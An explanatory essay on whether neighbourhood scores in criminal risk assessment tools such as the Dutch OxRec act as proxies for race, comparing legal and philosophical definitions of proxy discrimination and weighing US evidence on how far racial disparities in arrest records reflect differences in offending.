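# Proxies for Race and Real Differences in Crime Rates: Can the Two Be Told Apart?

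## The question and a worked example

Police, courts and probation services often have to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Many now use a risk assessment tool, which turns facts about the person into a probability or a category such as "low" or "high". The designers of these tools almost always leave race out, but they keep other facts that correlate with it. A person's neighbourhood is one of the most disputed. Some critics hold that scoring people by neighbourhood amounts to scoring them by race. Defenders reply that crime is more common in some places than in others, and that forecasts are less accurate if they ignore this.

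The Netherlands has had this argument over a tool called OxRec. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), gives the history. The University of Oxford developed OxRec from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, and Dutch probation officers began using it in 2018. Their version uses thirteen facts about a person, including age, sex, past violent convictions, income and a "neighbourhood score", to estimate the chance that he or she will reoffend within one year and within two. Officers ran it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Swedish original also used migration background. The Dutch dropped that item because it would have sorted people directly by ethnicity, but they kept the neighbourhood score.

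In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck objected that the score can point indirectly to ethnicity, because people with a migration background make up a relatively large share of some districts. The responsible minister answered that the score selects on a suspect's socio-economic status and not on race, ethnicity, religion or descent. The inspectorate found that neither the minister nor the probation service had supported this denial, and it treats the score as a likely proxy. The service has since paused OxRec, though the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid said it wanted the tool back in use after improvements. Police in Durham, England, likewise included postcode among the 34 categories of data in their own tool, according to Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing*.

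A home address gives information about a person's race wherever people of different races live in different neighbourhoods. Maps in the Census Bureau's *Some of the Most Diverse Census Tracts in 2020 Were in Anchorage* (2024) show that in Washington, D.C., the largest group tends to be white in the north-west and Black in the east. The pattern is national. Brookings' *Neighborhood segregation persists for Black, Latino or Hispanic, and Asian Americans* reports that white people made up 54% of the population of the 100 largest American metropolitan areas in 2015–2019, but the average white resident lived in a neighbourhood that was 71% white. If every neighbourhood had the same mix, that figure would be 54%.

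Addresses also correlate with crime. Brown University (2021), describing Logan and Stults's analysis of the 2020 census, reports that most people of colour live in neighbourhoods with more crime than their white peers do, whatever their household income. This bears on the Dutch minister's reply, because if Black and white households with equal incomes live in different places, a neighbourhood score still separates them by race. The finding is American and proves nothing about Dutch cities, but it shows that a score can track both socio-economic status and race. Establishing that a score tracks socio-economic status therefore does not rule out that it also tracks race.

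### Four letters

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2025) uses three letters for the parts of such a dispute. P is the variable that may be a proxy, here the neighbourhood; Hellman often uses the American zip code as an example. S is the protected trait, here race. Law or morality restricts its use in decisions. T is the target the decision-maker wants to predict, here committing a crime. Neighbourhood is facially neutral, meaning that it does not mention race. People disagree about whether correlation with S is enough to make such a variable a proxy, or whether it needs a closer tie to S.

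Crime prediction needs a fourth letter, Y, because nobody can observe T directly. Police never learn of many crimes, and many that they do learn of end without an arrest. Tool designers therefore use Y, a recorded event, as a label in place of the crime. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), points out that most tools which purport to predict crime in fact predict arrest. The two match only loosely. According to FBI figures she cites for 2017, American police cleared 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences by arrest. Anyone citing a base rate, the share of a group in which an event occurs, therefore has to specify whether the event is the crime or the arrest.

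### Two cases with the same arrest record

A hypothetical town has two districts, West and East, each with 10,000 residents. One racial group lives in West and another in East, so P and S coincide. For simplicity, we assume that nobody commits more than one crime and that police never arrest an innocent person. Over a year, police arrest 300 people from West and 600 from East, so the arrest rates are 3% and 6%. A tool built on these records will give an East resident twice the score of a West resident.

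At least two different situations could have produced these records. In case 1, a thousand people offend in each district, and the police catch 30% of the offenders in West but 60% in East, perhaps because they patrol East more heavily. In case 2, a thousand people offend in West and two thousand in East, and the police catch 30% of offenders in both districts.

| | Residents who offend | Offenders whom police arrest | Arrest rate |
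|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, West | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Case 1, East | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Case 2, West | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Case 2, East | 20% | 30% | 6% |

The ambiguity comes from a simple product. Writing Pr for probability, for each group:

Pr(Y | S) = Pr(T | S) × Pr(Y | T, S)

A group's arrest rate equals the share of its members who offend times the chance that an offender gets arrested. Arrest records reveal only the arrest rate. East's 6% could come from 10% × 60%, 20% × 30%, or any other pair of numbers with the same product. Ten more years of records would make the 3% and 6% estimates more precise but still wouldn't reveal the two factors behind each rate.

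Checking the tool's forecasts against later arrests does not distinguish the two cases either. In both, about 6% of East residents and 3% of West residents are later arrested, as the scores predicted. The tool therefore passes the check even in case 1, where East residents are no more likely to commit a crime than West residents. Real cities are only partly segregated, which makes the gap between districts smaller but leaves the same two explanations for it. If each district were 80% one group and 20% the other, and arrest rates depended on the group, the districts' rates would be 5.4% and 3.6%.

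Going further requires an estimate of one of the factors on the right from a source other than the arrest records. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses two national surveys, one of crime victims and one of drug use, to estimate how often a crime of a given type leads to an arrest in each group. It then divides the number of arrests by that figure to estimate the number of crimes. For East, 600 arrests would imply 1,000 offences if 60% of offences led to an arrest, and 2,000 if 30% did. The method therefore depends on how well the surveys measure that percentage.

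### Distortion and offending difference

The two cases are pure examples of a distinction Mayson draws. A racial disparity in crime data may be a distortion, as in case 1, where the groups commit the crime at the same rate but enforcement or reporting skews the record. Or one group may commit the crime more often, as in case 2. She complains that some people in the debate over risk assessment assume every disparity is distortion while others assume it reflects offending, and that the debate makes no progress because neither side states its assumption. She takes no position on whether higher arrest rates for violence among Black defendants in several well-known data sets reflect offending, writing that she has "neither the data nor the expertise to judge".

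She also says that a difference in offending would not show that any group has an innate propensity to crime. In her account, crimes of poverty vary by race because society has segregated communities of colour and deprived them of resources, and white men commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime because they hold most of the senior positions in finance. So a "real" difference here means only that the crimes took place at different rates, whatever the causes, which may well include injustice.

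The distinction matters because the remedy for one case does harm in the other. In case 1, a designer who knew the chances of arrest could divide them out and get a 10% risk of offending in both districts. If the designer can neither make this correction nor find a less skewed label, Mayson thinks the data should not be used for risk assessment at all. In case 2, the same correction would make the tool report equal risk in two districts where one has twice as many offenders, and the tool would miss more of the crimes committed in East. Mayson argues that, because most crime takes place within racial groups, the victims of those missed crimes would mostly be people of colour.

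She holds that when groups truly offend at different rates, no adjustment inside the tool can remove the disparity without making the tool less informative. Going back to a judge's intuition does not remove it either, because human prediction also extrapolates from an unequal past. The response to a high score can change, though. It is now usually restraint, but it might be support, such as services that address a person's circumstances. A reader can accept the distinction without accepting this recommendation, which is much more contestable.

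Correcting a distortion may also require taking race into account, which conflicts with the instinct to remove every racial clue from the data. Mayson recalls that as a public defender in New Orleans, she could infer little about a Black man from three past arrests, because police there constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. A white man with three arrests was highly unusual. A tool that counts arrests without considering race gives both men the same score, and so overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. The distortion here is in a predictor, whereas in the two-case example it was in the label. Corbett-Davies and Goel, whom Mayson cites, call the latter problem label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

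In real data, distortion and a difference in offending can occur together. Suppose that 15% of East residents offend and police catch 40% of them. The arrest rate is again 6%. East now has one and a half times West's rate of offending, and its offenders are one and a third times as likely to be arrested, so its arrest rate is still double West's. The two effects can also work in opposite directions. If 24% of East residents offended and police caught only a quarter of them, the arrest rate would still be 6%, but it would understate the difference in offending. In support of this possibility, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that for assault and robbery the chance of arrest was generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made arrests less often in places where Black offenders formed a larger share. The better question is therefore usually how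 much of each there is, for which crime and in which place, and Mayson concedes that it will sometimes have no answer.

### The factual question and the normative one

So far the question has been a factual one about where the correlation between neighbourhood, race and recorded crime comes from. Whether a real difference in offending would make it acceptable to count someone's neighbourhood against them is a separate question, which better crime counts cannot settle. Suppose a perfect survey proved case 2. Eight thousand of East's ten thousand residents would still commit no crime, yet each of them would get the higher score because of what some neighbours do. A defender of the tool can answer that every forecast treats people partly according to the group the data put them in, and that ignoring a real difference also harms people.

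Discrimination law already treats these questions separately. Hellman stresses that legal and moral norms restrict the use of race both when race is useless as a predictor and when it predicts well. If accuracy does not justify using race itself, then accuracy alone cannot justify using neighbourhood. A defender needs a further argument, for instance that neighbourhood differs from race in a way that matters morally, or that the gain in public safety is large enough. The evidence for a large gain is weak. The Dutch probation service itself estimated that the neighbourhood score changes OxRec's probabilities by between 0 and 2% on average. *Examining Whether Practical Measures of Neighborhood Characteristics Improve Correctional Risk Assessment Tools*, which covered 10,548 people under supervision in the community, found that adding neighbourhood information to an Ohio tool did not significantly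 improve five of six models.

American law uses two terms here. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as a tool would if it added points for being Black. It is not always unlawful, but whoever does it must meet a heavy burden to justify it.

A neutral rule has a disparate impact when it burdens one group more than another, for example when using neighbourhood in a score raises the scores of Black defendants more often than those of white defendants. Where the law recognises disparate impact claims, such a rule also needs a justification, but Hellman describes this requirement as considerably easier to meet.

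European lawyers roughly divide discrimination into direct and indirect. The Dutch government relied on that division in an answer to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026). It said that OxRec makes no direct distinction by race or ethnicity, but that in the inspectorate's view OxRec's neighbourhood and income items may discriminate indirectly.

The word "proxy" matters so much in these disputes because it can change how the use of a variable is judged. On Hellman's account, someone who calls neighbourhood a proxy for race is claiming that the law or morality should judge its use as if the decision-maker had used race itself.

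## What makes a neutral variable a proxy for race

There is no agreed test for when a neutral variable is a proxy for race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports that computer programmers have no common definition of a racial proxy and that American courts apply the idea unpredictably. Judges have called geographic location and ancestry proxies for race, but they have declined to find proxy discrimination in the use of a pending criminal charge, which also correlates strongly with race.

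Scholars and judges disagree about how a variable must be connected to race before using it amounts to using race. Some scholars look for a particular statistical pattern, and others look for a history of discrimination. American judges applying the Constitution look for intent.

### Carrying information about race and using it

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of competing definitions, objects to the loosest one, which counts any variable that correlates with race as a proxy for it. In Tschantz's example, the result of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia is hardly using it as a stand-in for race, however strong the correlation, because the test is much more closely related to the disease than race is.

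A variable's correlation with race also depends on the population measured. Tschantz imagines a variable that is uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. If a company markets a tool worldwide but most of its users are in Atlanta, it isn't obvious which of these correlations should determine whether the tool contains a proxy.

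Tschantz distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use, which people tend to confuse. Proxy capacity is how well a neutral variable P can predict a sensitive attribute S, such as race. Proxy use is whether the decision depends on P. Addresses can predict race, but a probation service that keeps them on file and never includes them in its scores is not using them as a proxy.

One simple definition of use asks whether changing P alone can change the result. Let m be the model, x the other facts about a person, and p and p′ two neighbourhoods. The tool uses neighbourhood if, for some x, p and p′,

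m(x, p) ≠ m(x, p′)

An auditor can check this by scoring the same record twice, once with an address in West and once with one in East. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) had already combined the two ideas, defining proxy discrimination as the presence of features that correlate with a protected class and causally influence a system's output. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) propose tests of capacity and use for direct discrimination in EU law.

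Both are matters of degree. OxRec uses neighbourhood in this sense, but only slightly if the Dutch probation service's own estimate is right.

Changing one input at a time can miss an indirect use. Suppose a designer deletes postcode from a tool but keeps the number of past arrests, and police make more arrests in East because they patrol it more heavily. Changing the address on a record no longer changes the score, but living in East still raises a person's score because it raises their number of arrests. Tschantz describes another definition that catches such cases by letting the other facts change along with P. But it misses some cases that the simple definition catches, because P's direct effect on the score and its effect through other facts can cancel out.

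Capacity and use aren't enough to make a variable a convincing proxy for race. The sickle-cell test has both, but there is no sign that it is useful *because* it tracks race.

### Predicting through race

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) build their definition on that missing element. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others and is useful to the decision-maker "at least in part" because of that burden. In forecasting, this means P predicts T because P tracks S. One can check by comparing people who are alike in S. If P no longer predicts T among them, its information came from S.

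Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership probably predicts insurance claims because members are more likely to come from families with these variants. Among people with the same genetic risk, it would probably predict nothing, so it is a proxy for genes. Membership also correlates with race, and the higher prices may fall disproportionately on Black customers. Yet Prince and Schwarcz think it is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

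The insurer doesn't have to know any of this. Prince and Schwarcz consider such unintentional cases almost inevitable in machine learning when the law forbids using a predictive trait and no permitted data capture the same information more directly. Removing the obvious substitutes leads the algorithm to use less obvious ones.

The two-district town shows how the check works. Suppose West is 80% group A and 20% group B, East is the reverse, and the arrest rates are 3.6% in West and 5.4% in East. These rates could arise if members of group A have a 3% chance of arrest and members of group B a 6% chance, wherever they live. Knowing a person's address then doesn't improve the prediction once their group is known, so neighbourhood is purely a proxy. The same rates would also arise if everyone in West had a 3.6% chance and everyone in East a 5.4% chance, whatever their group. In that case neighbourhood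 predicts equally well within each group and is not a proxy.

Neither result shows whether the arrests track crime. Heavier patrols could raise everyone's risk of arrest in East, so neighbourhood can pass this check even if East has no more crime than other neighbourhoods.

Hellman agrees that the account handles the Facebook case well. She uses a simpler version of the case, in which the group supports people with a genetic disease and the law forbids insurers to use genetic information. Her counterexample is a case she calls Unintentional Redlining, after American lenders' refusal to serve Black districts. A bank trains an algorithm on data without racial labels. The algorithm uses zip code to predict who will repay a loan, and the bank ends up turning away Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately. Many people would call zip code a proxy for race here, even though it also tracks wealth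 and income and so would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race.

This counts against Prince and Schwarcz only if a proxy must owe *all* its predictive power to race, which is how Hellman reads them. But their phrase "at least in part" would make zip code a proxy if it predicted the outcome even slightly less well among people of the same race. The drawback of this reading is that wherever race predicts the outcome, a great many variables become proxies to some small degree.

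### Past discrimination

Another response to Unintentional Redlining is to ask why zip code and race correlate. Hellman thinks a history of discrimination or injustice plausibly explains the correlation. She proposed, and later criticised, an account on which P is a proxy for S when the two correlate because of such a history.

Gabbrielle Johnson, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, defines proxies by their causal history in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). As Hellman quotes the definition, a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with acts of discrimination against a protected class. Johnson calls the focus on statistical correlation "a red herring", since the feature and the class need not correlate today.

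The government-sponsored Home Owners' Loan Corporation used redlining maps, and Black Americans lost wealth for generations as a result. By 2019, Black people no longer made up most of the residents of the redlined neighbourhoods, according to Planetizen's *Historical Redlining Maps No Longer a Proxy for Black America*. That headline uses "proxy" in the correlational sense. On Johnson's account, a company that set its prices by the maps today could still be using a proxy for race, because discrimination against Black people helped determine which neighbourhoods the maps mark.

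The Facebook group is a counterexample because people with a genetic disease, and their families, would probably seek one another out even in a society that had never discriminated against them. The account therefore excludes a case that looks like a clear proxy, and it may also include too many others. Past discrimination has affected schooling, jobs and incomes as well as addresses, so it has contributed to many of the facts a tool might use. Anyone applying the account needs a way to say how much discrimination must contribute to a fact before that fact counts as a proxy.

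### The decision-maker's purpose

Historically, people used the term "proxy discrimination" for something deliberate. Prince and Schwarcz recount how, after mid-century laws barred American banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many of these firms refused to serve mainly Black areas instead. Insurance textbooks from the 1950s stressed to underwriters that it was important to determine an applicant's race and ethnicity. The intentional account, on which P is a proxy for S when someone chose P to select by S, fits this history even though this redlining, according to studies that Prince and Schwarcz cite, did not accurately reflect risk in those areas. A test based only on predictive power might miss such a case.

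The US Supreme Court adopted a version of this view in the 1979 *Feeney* case. On this view, neither of Hellman's cases involves a proxy, because the insurer and the bank wanted only accurate forecasts. Machine learning would also involve almost no proxies, because an algorithm has no purposes of its own and few designers tell one to sort people by race.

Intentions are also hard to observe, so courts have to infer them. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that when a variable correlates strongly and conspicuously with race but does little to achieve a lawful goal, it is hard to believe that a decision-maker is using it innocently. By that reasoning, an official who insisted on keeping neighbourhood data in the Ohio or Dutch tool would raise suspicion, because the data brought only small gains. This wouldn't prove a racial purpose, since people also keep useless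 variables out of habit.

### Hellman's two prior questions

The statistical account fits the Facebook case, the historical account fits Unintentional Redlining, and the intentional account fits neither. In her October 2025 draft, Hellman argues that people use "proxy" in all these ways and that the word's ordinary meaning can't show which is correct. She thinks the question is when to treat P as if it were S, which would make using P much harder to justify but would not ban it.

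Tschantz, who takes a technical approach, reaches a compatible conclusion, arguing that no single definition of a proxy is clearly correct and that any attempt to catch every kind would forbid almost all classification.

Hellman holds that what counts as a proxy depends on the setting. When a club member cannot attend a meeting and names another member to vote in her place, that person is her proxy. If the rules let the club president choose the substitute, the club might still call that person a proxy, but the substitute should not count as the absent member, because a vote is supposed to be an exercise of her own autonomy. Likewise, what should count as a proxy in discrimination depends on what discrimination is and why it matters.

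Discrimination is roughly treating someone worse because of a trait, and philosophers disagree about what "because" means here. Hellman imagines a manager, Jack, choosing between Jane, who is white, and Jamal, who is Black. Jack consciously rejects race as a factor, but unconsciously sees Jamal as less qualified because of his race. Jack has discriminated by race if "because" refers to what caused his decision, but not if it refers to the reasons he himself acts on.

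On the reasons view, only the intentional account is possible. An algorithm does not act for reasons, so it uses no proxies for race unless a person told it to find them. One could object that some algorithmic processes are enough like acting for a reason, a possibility Hellman leaves open. The causes view allows all three accounts, because race can affect where someone lives, and the address can affect the score. It excludes only features with no causal link to race.

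Choosing among the remaining accounts requires a view of why the law restricts the use of race at all. Hellman holds, without defending the view here, that distinctions by race are unusually likely to demean people, so a proxy for race must have a similar expressive force. She thinks a hiring algorithm that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex, because excluding them expresses much the same thing as excluding women. A preference for applicants whose parents did not go to college is not a proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to admit more Black and Latino students. Zip code in lending falls between the two. Hellman finds it a plausible proxy because people associate lending by district with race. For her, the history behind this association matters only because it produced the association.

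Someone with a different theory of why race is protected will count different variables as proxies. Prince and Schwarcz think that laws against statistically rational discrimination exist mainly to prevent certain outcomes for protected groups, so they care little about what a practice expresses. Someone who thinks these laws exist mainly to stop old injustices from compounding would have a reason to prefer Johnson's account.

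Hellman also objects to Johnson's method. Johnson aims to describe what a proxy is without building in a moral judgement, but tests the theory on cases that feel "morally dubious". Hellman suspects that those feelings reflect views about when P *should* count as S. Hellman quotes Johnson's defence that such a feeling is a fallible but useful sign of a real explanatory connection to a protected class.

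That defence seems fair within limits. Doctors use pain to find fractures, but the definition of a fracture doesn't mention pain. Likewise, Johnson's definition mentions only acts of discrimination and their effects, which historians can investigate without consulting their moral feelings. We can also use the definition to overrule a feeling, as we would if the Facebook group had no discriminatory history behind it. But the defence does not establish that moral unease points to *this* connection. The unease about zip codes might come from the history, from what the practice expresses or from the harm to the people turned away. So Johnson's account can be properly descriptive, but Hellman is right that the cases do not show it to be the only correct one.

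The philosopher Lily Hu, whom Hellman discusses, argues that the search for proxies starts from a mistake, because some of the correlations an algorithm finds are part of what it is to be Black socially. If heavy policing were one of them, a long arrest record would be closer to an aspect of race than to a proxy for it. Hellman replies that the distinction often has no practical effect, because the law should treat a proxy as it treats the trait itself.

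### Postcode and past arrests

For postcode, the evidence each account requires is fairly clear. The statistical account requires arrest rates for people of the same race in different postcodes. The historical account requires a local housing history, so a conclusion about Washington, D.C., may not apply to Rotterdam. The intentional account requires evidence about the designers. When the Dutch dropped migration background from OxRec, they kept its neighbourhood score, which correlates with ethnicity, but this does not show that they chose the score for that correlation.

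The number of past arrests is harder to classify because it depends on a person's conduct as well as on policing. People who offend often are more likely to have an arrest record, whatever their race, so the count should predict new arrests within each racial group. That makes it at most a partial proxy on the statistical account.

But suppose that two racial groups offend equally and police arrest members of one twice as readily. A high arrest count is then partly a sign of belonging to that group. This helps predict Y, a new arrest, because the same police will probably make the next arrests too, but it doesn't help predict T, a new crime. So the count can be partly a proxy for race in a tool that predicts arrest. If a tool could predict crime itself, the count's racial content would only add error. Mayson was worried about this error in the case of the three arrests in New Orleans.

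The verdicts below extend the accounts to crime tools. "Expressive" stands for Hellman's own view, which she applies to lending and not to crime.

| Account | Postcode | Number of past arrests | Does a real difference in offending defeat the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone | Proxy wherever housing is segregated | Proxy wherever arrest counts differ by race | No |
| Statistical | Proxy so far as it predicts through race | Probably a partial proxy at most | Only if the difference also appears among people of the same race |
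| Historical | Proxy where discrimination shaped who lives where | Proxy where discrimination shaped who has a record | No |
| Intentional | Not a proxy unless someone chose it to select by race | Not a proxy unless someone chose it to select by race | Usually, because forecasting crime is a different purpose |
| Expressive | Plausible, but less clear than in lending | Open, since an arrest also says something about alleged conduct | No |

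### The defence from real base rates

Defenders of these tools usually reply that postcode reflects real differences in crime. On the statistical account, whether that reply succeeds depends on what explains the differences. If crime is more common in East among residents of every race, neighbourhood predicts crime within racial groups and is not a proxy for race. If crime is more common there only because one racial group lives in East and offends more, neighbourhood predicts crime *through* race and is a proxy, however accurate the forecasts are. A defender who proves a racial difference in offending could therefore help to show that neighbourhood is a proxy.

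Prince and Schwarcz accept this consequence. They call such discrimination "rational" but still object to it, because even when the predictions are accurate, it produces the outcome the law was meant to prevent. They also point to a partial solution. If race predicts an outcome only because it tracks something measurable, a proxy adds less to a tool that measures that thing directly. In crime prediction, the obvious candidates also have problems. Income might explain part of a difference in offending, but the Dutch inspectorate thought that OxRec's income item, too, might discriminate indirectly.

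The historical account is harder for the defender to answer. Mayson traces crimes of poverty to segregation and deprivation, and if she is right, a real difference in offending is another effect of discrimination. Showing that the difference is real would not rule out discrimination as its cause. The defender would have to show that discrimination does not explain why the variable picks out the people it does.

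The defence succeeds easily on the intentional account, perhaps too easily. A designer who picks postcode to forecast crime has not picked it to select by race. This holds even in case 1, where people in the districts offend at the same rate and the records are wrong, as long as the designer believes the records. The defence fails if the designer chose postcode because many residents are Black and the designer thought this made them likelier to offend. It would fail even if that belief were true.

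On Hellman's view, counting someone's neighbourhood against them expresses the same thing whether or not the prediction is accurate. But calling a variable a proxy only means that its use needs a stronger justification, so someone defending its use can still cite the base rate and argue that the crimes prevented outweigh the harm to people with higher scores. To make that argument, they have to show a difference in crimes, not just in arrests.

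## How far racial differences in crime records reflect offending

To show that racial groups commit crimes at different rates, researchers need a count that does not depend on whom the police arrested. American police cleared 47.4% of known violent crimes and 17.4% of known property crimes in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). These shares are close to the 2017 figures that Mayson cites. Clearing a crime usually means arresting and charging someone, but it can also mean identifying an offender whom police cannot arrest, for instance because the offender has died.

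Those figures leave out crimes that nobody reported. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimate that police learned of roughly 60% of serious nonfatal violence and 30% of property crime in 2024. "Serious" here excludes simple assault, which involves neither a weapon nor a serious injury. Multiplying these reporting rates by the clearance rates suggests that police clear roughly three in ten serious violent crimes and one in twenty property crimes. Arrest records could therefore be heavily distorted, but these figures do not establish whether they are.

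Researchers have tried to measure offending without relying on arrest records by asking victims about their attackers, counting homicide victims, and asking people what crimes they have committed.

### Victims' descriptions of offenders

The National Crime Victimization Survey, which the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics sponsors, is the main American source on crimes that police may not know about. Interviewers ask a national sample of people aged 12 and over what crimes they have suffered. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney 2026) contrasts the survey with the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), in which the FBI collects the incidents that police record. The survey's interviewers also ask victims of violence about the offender's race, and no police decision affects the answers.

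*Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) appears to be the Bureau's latest comparison of these descriptions with arrests by race. In 2018, 12.5% of American residents were Black and 60.4% were white, counting Hispanic people separately.

| Share of each total, 2018 | Offenders in all incidents | Offenders in incidents reported to police | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
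| Nonfatal violence, Black | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| Nonfatal violence, white | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| Serious nonfatal violence, Black | 35.9% | 42.8% | 36.1% |
| Serious nonfatal violence, white | 43.8% | 40.9% | 38.7% |

These shares let us roughly separate offending from the chance of arrest, which we could not do from arrest records alone in the two-district town. Per resident, police made 3.5 times as many arrests of Black people as of white people for nonfatal violence. By victims' accounts, there were 2.7 times as many Black offenders as white offenders per resident. The remaining factor, about 1.3, is the difference in the chance that an offence led to an arrest (2.7 × 1.3 ≈ 3.5). For serious violence, the arrest ratio is 4.5, the product of 4.0 for offending and about 1.1 for the chance of arrest. For both Black and white people, Beck found no statistically significant difference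 between their share of serious offenders and their share of arrestees. On this evidence, most of the Black–white disparity in arrests for violence reflects offending.

The factor of 1.3 also seems to arise before the police make any decision. The ratio of Black to white offenders is almost the same among incidents that police heard about as among arrestees. People were apparently more likely to report an incident when the offender was Black. This may be because of the offender's race, or because those incidents more often were robberies or involved weapons. The shares cannot separate these explanations.

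The match is much worse for Hispanic people, who made up 12.0% of offenders in serious incidents reported to police but 21.4% of arrestees. Beck thinks this gap may exist partly because victims cannot always tell whether an attacker is Hispanic.

"Violent crime" also covers offences with very different racial patterns. Victims described 51% of robbers as Black, but 34% of offenders in aggravated assaults, 23% in simple assaults and 22% in rapes and sexual assaults. A base rate for violent crime as a whole therefore depends on the mix of offences it includes.

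The survey cannot cover homicide, and it provides no comparable check on arrests for property crime because victims of theft or burglary often never see the offender. Even for violence, victims did not give the offender's race or ethnicity in 14% of incidents, and the rest of the data relies on their perception. The sample is also too small to detect moderate differences. The Black share of serious offenders in reported incidents was 6.7 percentage points above the Black share of arrestees, and even that gap was not statistically significant. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that the shares are equal.

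Newer surveys have not resolved this. Tapp and Coen report that in 2024 victims described the offenders as Black in 27.7% of violent incidents and as white in 46.9%, excluding the 19% of incidents in which they did not know. These shares are similar to Beck's for 2018, although Tapp and Coen count incidents while Beck counts offenders, so an offence committed by a group adds more to Beck's count. Tapp and Coen do not compare their figures with arrests by race. The Bureau was also testing new questions in 2024, so only half the usual sample answered the old ones. The estimated share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% to 73% in a single year, which seems unlikely to be a real change in behaviour. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, warns that the small sample and low response rate make it hard to draw conclusions about trends.

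Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, give the first results for 2025, but not by the offender's race. The final report is due in 2027. Their figures do show that reported rates depend heavily on the survey's questions. The half of the 2024 sample that answered the new questions reported 28.7 violent victimisations per 1,000 people, compared with 23.3 in the half that answered the old ones. For rape and sexual assault, the rates were 3.2 and 2.0. If the old questions missed that much crime, they may also have missed it unevenly across groups, though nobody can tell from the totals in which direction.

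### Homicide victims

Killings are harder to overlook than assaults, and death certificates record them whether or not police arrest anyone. Using mortality data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Violence Policy Center's *Black Americans Accounted for More Than Half of U.S. Homicide Victims* (2026) reports that Black Americans were killed at a rate of 22.4 per 100,000 in 2024, 6.4 times the white rate. Black people were 13.7% of the population and 52.2% of homicide victims. Police data show similar rates for 2023. *Homicide Victimization in the United States, 2023* (Remrey, 2025) reports 21.3 per 100,000 for Black people and 3.2 for white people.

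Biased arrests could not produce a sixfold difference in the rates at which people are killed. But these rates are evidence of who kills only because killers and victims are usually of the same race. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues analysed police data from 16 states in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* and found that, for Black and white offenders alike, at least four-fifths of murders had a victim of the offender's own race. In FBI tables compiled in OpenCrime's *Crime Victimization*, Black people account for 58% of arrests for murder and white people for 39%, close to their shares of murder victims in 2023 (56% and 41%).

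The arrest figures may understate the racial difference in offending. Remrey found that police cleared 43% of killings of Black people by arrest, compared with 52% of killings of white people. If the unsolved cases resemble the solved ones, Black killers escape arrest more often than white killers, mostly in cases where the victim was Black.

For nonfatal violence, too, inferring offenders' race from victims' race would miss most of the racial difference in offending that victims describe. Black and white Americans experienced nonfatal violence at nearly the same rate in 2024, 23.4 and 22.1 victimisations per 1,000 people, according to Tapp and Coen. Yet victims described offenders as Black more than twice as often as the Black share of the population would predict.

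Homicide is also a tiny part of what risk assessment tools usually predict. In OpenCrime's table, murder accounts for about one arrest in 700, and the FBI's category of violent crime, which excludes simple assault, accounts for about 6% of arrests. So the evidence that arrests track offending is strongest for offences that make up a small fraction of arrests, while a tool that predicts "any new arrest" mostly predicts arrests for other offences.

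### Self-reported offending and drug arrests

Researchers can also ask people directly what crimes they have committed. The answers don't depend on the police or on what victims perceived, and asking is almost the only way to study offences that have no victim to interview. But people forget, some lie, and the most active offenders may be in prison or hard to find. Fogliato and colleagues add that researchers have collected such data mainly from young people in particular places. One well-known study, Pathways to Desistance, followed adolescents in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, and its results may not hold for older people elsewhere.

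The sociologists Robert Sampson, Jeffrey Morenoff and Stephen Raudenbush used self-reports to study violence among almost 3,000 young people in Chicago between 1995 and 2002. The odds of committing violence were 85% higher for Black participants than for white ones. This difference is much smaller than the ratios for arrests or homicide, but the measures aren't directly comparable. A fistfight can count as violence in a self-report study, and asking whether someone has been violent doesn't measure how often or how severely. Still, the study found a difference in the same direction without using arrest records.

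Drug arrests, by contrast, differ by race much more than reported drug use does. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health, an annual federal survey, has long found that Black and white Americans report using illegal drugs at broadly similar rates. In OpenCrime's table, Black people account for 29.7% of drug arrests, or roughly 2.7 times as many per person as everyone else. If use is about equal, almost all of that gap has to come from differences in the chance of arrest. This is close to case 1 in the two-district town, where people in both districts offended equally but police caught more of them in East.

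This is plausible because police learn of these crimes in different ways. A robbery victim calls the police and describes the robber, but nobody involved in a drug sale is likely to call. Officers find most drug offences by searching for them, so arrests depend heavily on where they patrol and whom they stop. Fogliato and colleagues write that there is ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police pursue in this way.

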